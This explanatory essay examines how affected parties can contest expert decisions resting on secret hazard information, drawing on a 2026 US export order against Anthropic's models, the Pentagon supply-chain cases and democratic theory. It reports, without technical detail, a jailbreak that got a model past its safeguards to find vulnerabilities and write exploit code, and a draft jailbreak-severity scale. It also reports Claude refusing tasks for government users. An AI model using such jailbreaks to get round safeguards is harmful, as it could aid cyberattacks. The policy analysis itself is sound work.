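# Contesting expert decisions whose reasons rest on secret hazard information

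## What does it mean for a decision to rest on secret hazard information?

Public bodies decide which technologies people may build, sell and use, and in most fields they show how they reached their decisions. For example, the US road-safety agency crashes cars with test dummies into walls. Its researchers then analyse the data, publish it and set national standards, as the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A carmaker that disputes a result can use the same data as the agency.

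An expert body may restrict, permit or recall a technology but keep its reasons secret because the evidence is classified, could help someone cause harm, or belongs to a company. Courts and officials have dealt with this problem for decades in security law and in the oversight of weapons and dangerous biology. It now arises in artificial intelligence too. According to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), the US government limited foreign nationals' access to the AI developer Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, and Anthropic took the models offline for a time. Can officials justify such a decision to the people it affects without disclosing their reasons, and can those people challenge it?

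### An invented case and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a new AI model. The regulator refuses because a classified test found that the model gives dangerous biological help. The developer replies that the regulator's staff ran the test badly. Nobody outside the regulator can look at the test, and the regulator says that publishing the questions and the model's answers would give readers the same dangerous help.

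Those questions and answers are hazard information, meaning information that could help a reader cause serious harm, such as the details of a dangerous capability or of a way past a safeguard. The developer is the affected party, meaning the person, firm or state whose position the decision changes and who wants to challenge it. It wants contestation, which means challenging a decision before someone who can change it, with enough knowledge of its grounds to answer them. Attacking the test in a newspaper may embarrass the regulator, but no editor can reverse the refusal. A judge can, but the developer cannot answer the test's findings on appeal if it has to guess what they were.

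If the case does go to court, the regulator may give the judge closed material, which is evidence that the decision-maker and the court see but the affected party and the public do not. Some countries hold closed hearings for this, without the developer or its lawyers in the room. The developer may receive a gist, a summary of the closed material meant to let it answer the case without revealing the secret. A gist can be nearly worthless if it only repeats what the developer already knew, such as "The test found dangerous biological help." If the gist adds that the testers had switched off the model's safety filters, the developer can reply that it never meant to release the model in that state. The court or the regulator might also bring in a cleared reviewer, an expert or oversight body with permission to see secret material to check a decision or a safety claim.

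### Four things that may be secret

People who complain of a "secret decision" may mean that the decision's existence, the rule behind it, the reasons for it, or the evidence is being kept from them. Some of these can be secret while others are known, and the remedy depends on which one is missing.

One example is the US system for reviewing AI models before release, which President Trump set up in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack and defence capabilities, and to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. Officials finished the framework by the start of August but have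 not published it.

Even the existence of a review can be secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that they took part in one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced that his company had submitted its Astra model. If he hadn't, a customer or competitor would have had no reason to think there was anything to challenge.

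Existence is usually the safest of the four to disclose, and some proposals require disclosing it even where they let everything else stay secret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) deals with researchers who withhold hazardous results. A committee would sign a public log entry listing the categories of material it had withheld and a date for reviewing the restriction, and outsiders could challenge the restriction without seeing the content. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers assessors working inside AI companies, one option lets a developer block publication of the findings but still requires it to disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. Disclosing existence can still be dangerous, though. For example, an announcement that a regulator has refused a particular model on biological grounds would show potential thieves which model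 to steal.

A secret rule also does harm because nobody can plan around it. The order makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, responsible for deciding which models cross the classified threshold and count as "covered frontier models". People briefed on the framework told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies that the White House did not invite to its meetings remained uninformed. A small developer in that position can't tell whether its next model will qualify, or whether officials have later misapplied their own threshold.

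The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld every record it found, 60 pages in all, but supplied what US lawyers call a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record. The public now knows that the rule is a seven-page Word document dated July 31, but its contents remain secret.

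The columnist in Semafor's *View* concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that using them here does not inspire confidence. But he adds that the reviews may give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That seems a good reason to keep test results secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the definition of which models the government tests.

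Reasons and evidence are harder to separate. In the invented case, the evidence is the questions, the answers and the scoring. The reasons are the steps from there to the refusal: the answers were more useful to an attacker than the threshold allows, and the safeguards would not stop a determined user, so the model cannot be released. A regulator can often state steps like these in general terms while withholding the evidence, which is what makes it possible to give a gist. But if the whole reason for the refusal is one specific thing the model suggested, the regulator cannot give the reason without revealing the suggestion.

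### Three kinds of secret

The reason for keeping material secret matters as much as which part is secret. Disputes about AI mix three kinds of secrecy. In the table, "weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model.

| Kind of secret | Who holds it | Who lacks it | What disclosure would damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified evaluations: test questions, thresholds, results | The testing agencies; the developer, so far as they choose to share | The public, rival developers, most other states, sometimes the developer itself | National security: adversaries could learn what a state can attack or defend |
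| Details of dangerous capabilities: the harmful help a model gives, ways past its safeguards | The developer's safety staff, government and outside testers, anyone who finds the same thing alone | The public, most researchers, customers who lose access | Public safety: a reader could use the details |
| Proprietary model data: training data, architecture, weights, filter settings | The developer | Users and rivals; regulators and outside testers in part | The developer's market position, and security too if weights or filter settings leak |

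Real files rarely fit only one row. Most of the records in the Protect Democracy case are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government withheld them on national security grounds and also as confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical example of the same overlap. A tester who can retrain a model and probe its safety filters learns ways around them that would help an attacker. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word may also let a tester work out the model's size and design, which would help a competitor.

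Kinds of secret information differ in who can lift the secrecy. A government can declassify a test, and a company can agree to disclose its own data. Hazard information stays dangerous whoever consents to its release, so a court can't use the usual remedy of ordering the holder to disclose it in open court. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that even the methods for drawing dangerous behaviour out of a model could be sensitive to share.

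All three also make it easy to hide a mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit on redaction, which means removing passages from a document before sharing or publishing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* summarises his proposal as allowing a developer to redact what is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not to redact a finding because it is unfavourable. An outsider who sees only the redacted document cannot tell whether the developer removed a passage for one of the permitted reasons or because it was unfavourable.

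### Who knows more than whom

In a typical security case, only the state has the file. AI changes this. The developer in the invented case trained the model, can question it freely and has its own test results, so the developer may well know the model better than the regulator does.

Outside testers often get little time or information. Charnock and colleagues report that two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. METR, another tester, received only an attestation from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Developers can also decide what they tell governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer aimed to share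 information with authorities when a model reached a critical capability, but kept discretion over the content and did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

Governments have since improved their position somewhat. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with five developers that allow tests in classified settings, and the developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers will therefore probably be able to withhold some of what they know about their models, and the government some of what it knows about its tests.

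Everyone else is much worse off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored on average 34% for openness about training data, 31% about how they reduce risks and 15% about their models' effects once in use. For a while, users and rivals could read the US testing centre's public assessments. Then White House officials told the centre to stop issuing them, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

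Other states depend on the access that the US government and the companies allow. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report citing Politico, says the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's institute until US officials have tested them. The institute is one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world, yet its director acknowledged that it had no access to one Anthropic model. It did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A hospital or smaller state that loses access to a model is as much an affected party as the developer, but would enter the dispute knowing almost nothing.

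### Three grounds of challenge

The developer in the invented case could challenge the refusal as unlawful, unfairly made or factually wrong. Each challenge requires different knowledge, so secrecy hinders some more than others.

A decision is unlawful if the body had no power to make it, or broke the law that governs that power. Statutes are public, so a developer can often argue this without seeing the test, but it needs to know what power the regulator claims. That can be unclear, as it is with the US framework. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says the administration set up the process without legislation or legal authority of any kind, and is in effect choosing which companies can release their products. The final executive order appears to meet this objection, because it disclaims any mandatory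 licensing or permit requirement, and a government may need little authority to invite volunteers. But it is disputed whether a developer could really refuse. When Protect Democracy asked for records showing the legal basis, the government identified a draft executive order and withheld it as privileged. The final order also creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer would have to find one elsewhere in the law.

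A decision is unfair if the body reached it improperly, for example by giving the developer no warning or no chance to reply, or by letting someone with a stake in the outcome decide. An unfair decision can still be correct, and a court that finds unfairness will often send the matter back to the regulator, which may make the same decision again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The objection is partly about fairness but mainly about error, because no outside party with the technical expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

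The developer's remaining claim, and the one it actually cares about, is that the test was wrong. This is plausible because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, testers with limited time and context can't re-run tests or make sense of odd results, so they may overstate a danger as well as miss one. But according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The regulator can therefore fairly reply that the developer's own clean results do not show that the regulator's alarming one was mistaken.

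To get further, someone has to ask which version of the model the testers used, how often they repeated the test, and whether the answers they scored as dangerous went beyond what an ordinary textbook offers. That information is all in the closed material. A judge can read it, but judges are seldom biologists, and on technical questions of national security they tend to give weight to the decision-maker's judgement instead of substituting their own. The developer therefore has the least information on the questions where a court is also least inclined to second-guess the regulator.

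## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models without giving details?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both, and the company turned them off for everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the order the most significant US government intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

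The dispute was much like the one between the invented developer and its regulator, because the two sides disagreed about what a test of the model had shown. But it ended in talks rather than a judgment. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and it is still unclear whether the order was justified.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order immediately suspended access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users. The company complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had so far offered only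 verbal evidence.

The government didn't publish the letter. A US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Outsiders had little else to go on besides Anthropic's description, so lawyers had to guess which power Commerce was using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) named the right statute but described the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, instead cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A customer who had drafted a legal challenge over that first weekend could easily have attacked the wrong rule.

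On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported. He didn't mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for vetted organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

S&P Global (2026) later described this as a partial reversal. Formally the reversal was complete, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on which further organisations could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the legal requirement ended.

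### Two accounts of the Amazon report

Both sides trace the order to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. These details come from Anthropic, and the government's side has not disputed them. The two sides disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered, and both main accounts come from people with a stake in the answer.

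David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or pull the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

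Anthropic said the technique was narrow and turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 12, the company said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. On June 30, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it said that many less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Neither statement mentions a request to fix the problem or pull the model, although saying whether officials made such a request would not require hazard information.

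If Anthropic's comparison is right, it is a strong reply to the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers a weapon. It is a weaker reply to another worry officials may have had, that someone who got past the safeguards once, even for a trivial result, might do so again for a serious one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public.

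Anthropic replies that the Amazon technique never came near the serious abilities. As a safety margin, the company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through only these. It says the technique got no further than this margin. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

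That last claim fits poorly with what the government told Congress. In July, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When they pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI, S&P Global reports. CAISI is also the body that, according to Anthropic, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

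The two statements can both be true. CAISI's researchers may have formed their view after June 12, or they may have thought the safeguards were strong but still considered this one gap too dangerous to leave open. Someone who could read the evaluation could probably settle the matter quickly. Without it, outsiders also can't rule out that hostility toward Anthropic influenced the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was in a separate fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

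### A private letter with the force of a rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. BIS normally changes these regulations by publishing a rule. It can also tell a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to invite public comment first.

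BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security, such a letter concerns dealings with specific customers and often comes before a broader public restriction. Secrecy makes some sense in those cases, since a suspect buyer who learns of the restriction early could stock up or switch suppliers. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world and a product that Anthropic had already released to the public. The order's existence could not stay secret once the product disappeared.

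When a company applies for an export licence, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler told the committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. This seems backwards in a case like this, because the government would have consulted more widely before letting a single foreign customer use Fable 5 than it did before withdrawing the model from everyone.

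The published letter also raised legal doubts unrelated to secret evidence. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

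It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. Under a "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights would probably qualify, but a customer who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the weights. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations and has said that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release.

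Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained about this. The essay finds the answer weak, because people can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet BIS doesn't treat supplying the program as a deemed export.

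Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce. He thinks the legal framework was plausible on its face, because some of a model's replies could be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. That theory would justify blocking those replies. To justify blocking everything, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, and only the two sides had seen the evidence on that.

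### Could anyone have taken it to court?

People who challenge a federal agency's decision in court usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act largely prevents such suits, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts officials' actions under that law from the APA's provisions on public rule-making and judicial review.

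A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that officials plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, because the company had not shown clearly enough that officials had exceeded their powers. Anthropic could have argued that answering a prompt is not an export, but showing that this was the better reading of the law would not have been enough. Its main complaint, that the Amazon finding was trivial, would have been much harder to bring before a judge.

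Anthropic didn't sue over the order, but another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that cloud access to a model is not a release of technology under the Act or the regulations. It also argued that Fable 5 and its replies are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected in sanctions law.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and neither Anthropic nor Lutnick gave the suit as a reason. The withdrawal left the court with no order to suspend. Judges usually dismiss such a case as moot, but Legion could have argued for continuing because Commerce kept the right to bring the requirement back.

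### How talks ended the order

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while the order was in force. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with the government's security concerns, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept out of the way to reduce friction. When the partial clearance came on June 26, it was still unclear what Anthropic had been required to do to get it.

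More details were public by June 30. Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its strongest models, a share of its computing power for government testing and research, and quick warning of significant jailbreaks.

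In a letter lifting the controls, seen by Reuters reporters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. This was in effect a conditional settlement, because he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

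In some ways the talks worked better than a lawsuit would have. Lutnick could change the decision, and within days Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it knew enough to run its own tests and answer. That comes close to contestation, and it happened quickly. But Lutnick was hearing a challenge to his own decision, and he never had to say whether he had been right. When a company fixes a flaw to get its product back and a department accepts the fix, that does not establish how serious the flaw was.

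Few others could have got the same access to officials as Anthropic, whose latest valuation had topped $900 billion and whose co-founder could meet a cabinet secretary. A hospital abroad that had built something on Fable 5 could only wait. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

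The order also affected companies that never received a letter. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. That process is officially voluntary, but a developer that saw Anthropic lose its two newest products overnight may not feel free to decline. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's public statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and the word "approve" seems at odds with a voluntary process.

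### Would a severity scale have produced better reasons?

Commerce could have disclosed a good deal without describing the jailbreak. Just Security suggested that it publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. One obstacle was the lack of an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is, beyond labels such as "cyber weapon" and "minor finding".

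After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale meant to supply one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get a level:

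| Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts on a dangerous task |
| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks does it work on? | The same technique works across many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill |
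| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix will be available for a long time, but not lower it.

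The draft uses Log4Shell, a real vulnerability, to show why the first question matters. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Applying the scale to the June dispute at least shows where the two sides disagree. Anthropic said that other models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, which would mean that the jailbreak added no capability and rated CJS-0. Sacks's term "cyber weapon" implies a large gain. With a shared scale, Commerce could have written that it rated the jailbreak CJS-3 and given the four scores, without revealing the technique or the code. Anthropic could then have replied that the first score was wrong and offered its comparison with other models as proof. That gist would have been much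 more useful than a letter with no details.

A score would not have settled who was right, because a score is only as good as the test behind it, and two parties with different tests will produce different scores. Commerce might also have accepted the low score for this result and raised the level anyway, arguing that the bypass showed a deeper weakness in the safeguards. The draft allows increases at the assessor's discretion and leaves the list of possible reasons open-ended, so a government that wanted a higher number could usually find a reason for one. But it would have to say that it had used its discretion, which is more than Commerce said in June.

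Governments also have reason to be wary of a scale that AI developers write to judge their own products. Measuring danger against what is already available favours developers over time, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. The draft also doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be before a government may recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic noted in June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

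### The Pentagon cases, where the reasons came out

Anthropic's other dispute with the government in 2026 shows what can happen once officials have to state their reasons. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. Formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on March 9.

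The California case came before Judge Rita Lin. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The memorandum's author, Emil Michael, was the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

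Anthropic saw this reasoning, and could answer it, only after it had sued. It submitted sworn evidence that it has no access to a model once the department has installed it, that an installed model can't change on its own, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before use. The government offered no rebuttal and stopped relying on the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin concluded that the original risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which the company could have cleared up if asked beforehand.

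The judge ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no notice or chance to respond, and had misapplied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary" to a supplier that argued openly over contract terms. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify upholding a designation with no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

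This took more than five months, but Lin had suspended the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. By comparison, the June order lasted 18 days. Courts may therefore not be too slow for fast-moving technology.

The statute in the California case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, could have prevented all this. It allows the defence secretary to limit disclosure of the basis for excluding a supplier if he finds in writing that disclosure would be riskier for national security than secrecy. His action is then not subject to review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a challenge to how the government awards a contract, and a company could argue that only this kind of suit is barred. On a broader reading, every kind is barred, so by withholding his reasons from the supplier the secretary would also withhold them from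 a judge, which would give an official with weak evidence more to gain from secrecy than one with strong evidence.

Lin didn't have to decide how far the bar extends. The government argued only that it had satisfied Anthropic's right to due process because the statute permits limits on disclosure. She replied that the government had produced no evidence that sensitive information had stopped it from notifying the company, and that it had filed the entire administrative record on the public docket.

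### The same record, the opposite result

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A supplier has 60 days from notice to file a challenge (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April, the court declined to suspend the designation, though it acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk and when urgency justifies shortened procedures. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced the order. The Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to Foretek (2026) in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

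On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, MeriTalk reports. He cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred its use in an overseas operation. He reasoned that a company willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training might supply a defence system that failed to engage when needed.

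Lin had considered the same incidents and thought they mattered little. The refusals at one agency involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Katsas held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a chance to contest it. Anthropic had told the court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that a determination dated March 3 reached it only on March 19. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the procurement act requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered this a harmless error. In the California case, where the Pentagon had skipped different steps under the other statute, Lin refused to assume that following them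 would have made no difference.

Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252 is about what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the procurement act covers "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, but held that the procurement act doesn't require one. The court asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security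 threat.

Neither result seems to have depended on closed material. The record in California was public, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says that both cases rest on the same operative facts and record. Disclosure therefore did not guarantee Anthropic a win, but it forced the government to give up a false claim about how Claude works. It also lets anyone compare the two judgments and decide which court weighed the incidents better, whereas nobody outside the talks can assess the June order in that way.

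Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) still treated Anthropic's challenge as undecided on November 13. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts under the procurement act, but Lin's permanent injunction stops it from doing so under section 3252.

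## Can a government owe reasons that it may not publish?

Unlike the Pentagon in the supply-chain cases, Commerce never gave reasons for the June order that outsiders could check. Political philosophers disagree about whether a democracy may ever make decisions whose reasons the public can't check. Most of them had espionage and the military in mind, but their arguments depend on who can check a hidden fact, and that problem is much the same when the fact is a model's answer to a question about a virus.

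### Power that people can contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from a Roman idea of freedom. On this view, according to Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014), a slave is unfree because someone else has the power to interfere with him at will. A kind master who never uses this power still has it. Pettit calls living free of such power freedom as non-domination.

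States constantly interfere with people through taxes, licences and bans. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that this coercion does not dominate people who share equally in controlling those in power. Elections provide some of that control, but they give a single company little of it and a foreign hospital none. Pettit's ideal state therefore also lets people contest particular decisions, which is why the article *Philip Pettit's model of contestatory democracy* calls it contestatory.

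To contest a decision effectively, the affected party needs a basis, a channel and a forum. The basis is stated reasons that the party can dispute. The channel is a way to bring the complaint, such as a right of appeal. The forum is a body that will hear the complaint fairly and can change the decision. If the invented regulator writes only "Your model is dangerous", the developer may have a right of appeal and a good judge but no reasons to dispute. Anthropic soon had a basis and a channel in June, but it had no independent forum.

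On a strict reading of Pettit, a government could never act on reasons it can't disclose, because the people subject to the decision would depend on officials' goodwill. The regulator would then have to either publish the dangerous answers or allow the model's release. Hardly anyone would accept that, so it matters whether something less than the full reasons can give people a basis for contesting the decision.

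### Publish the rule, keep the details

The best-known attempt to reconcile secrecy with democracy is the political theorist Dennis Thompson's article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). He treats the problem as a conflict within democracy. Citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see, but they may want policies that only work in secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) recounts that Thompson compared the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because officials can't ask the public whether it approves of a secret without revealing it.

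*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) sets out Thompson's two arguments for secrecy: that the secrecy is necessary, and that there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". In the invented case, the test is the first-order secret. Second-order publicity would mean that everyone can read and debate the rule on which tests may be secret, for how long, and who decides. If citizens have openly adopted such a rule, an official who withholds a test under it is doing what they asked.

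Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already set out conditions for this in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), and Sagar quotes them in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Under these conditions, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and to review the details once officials have carried it out. In Sagar's example, a government would have to win approval for having secret prisons at all, but could keep any particular prison secret.

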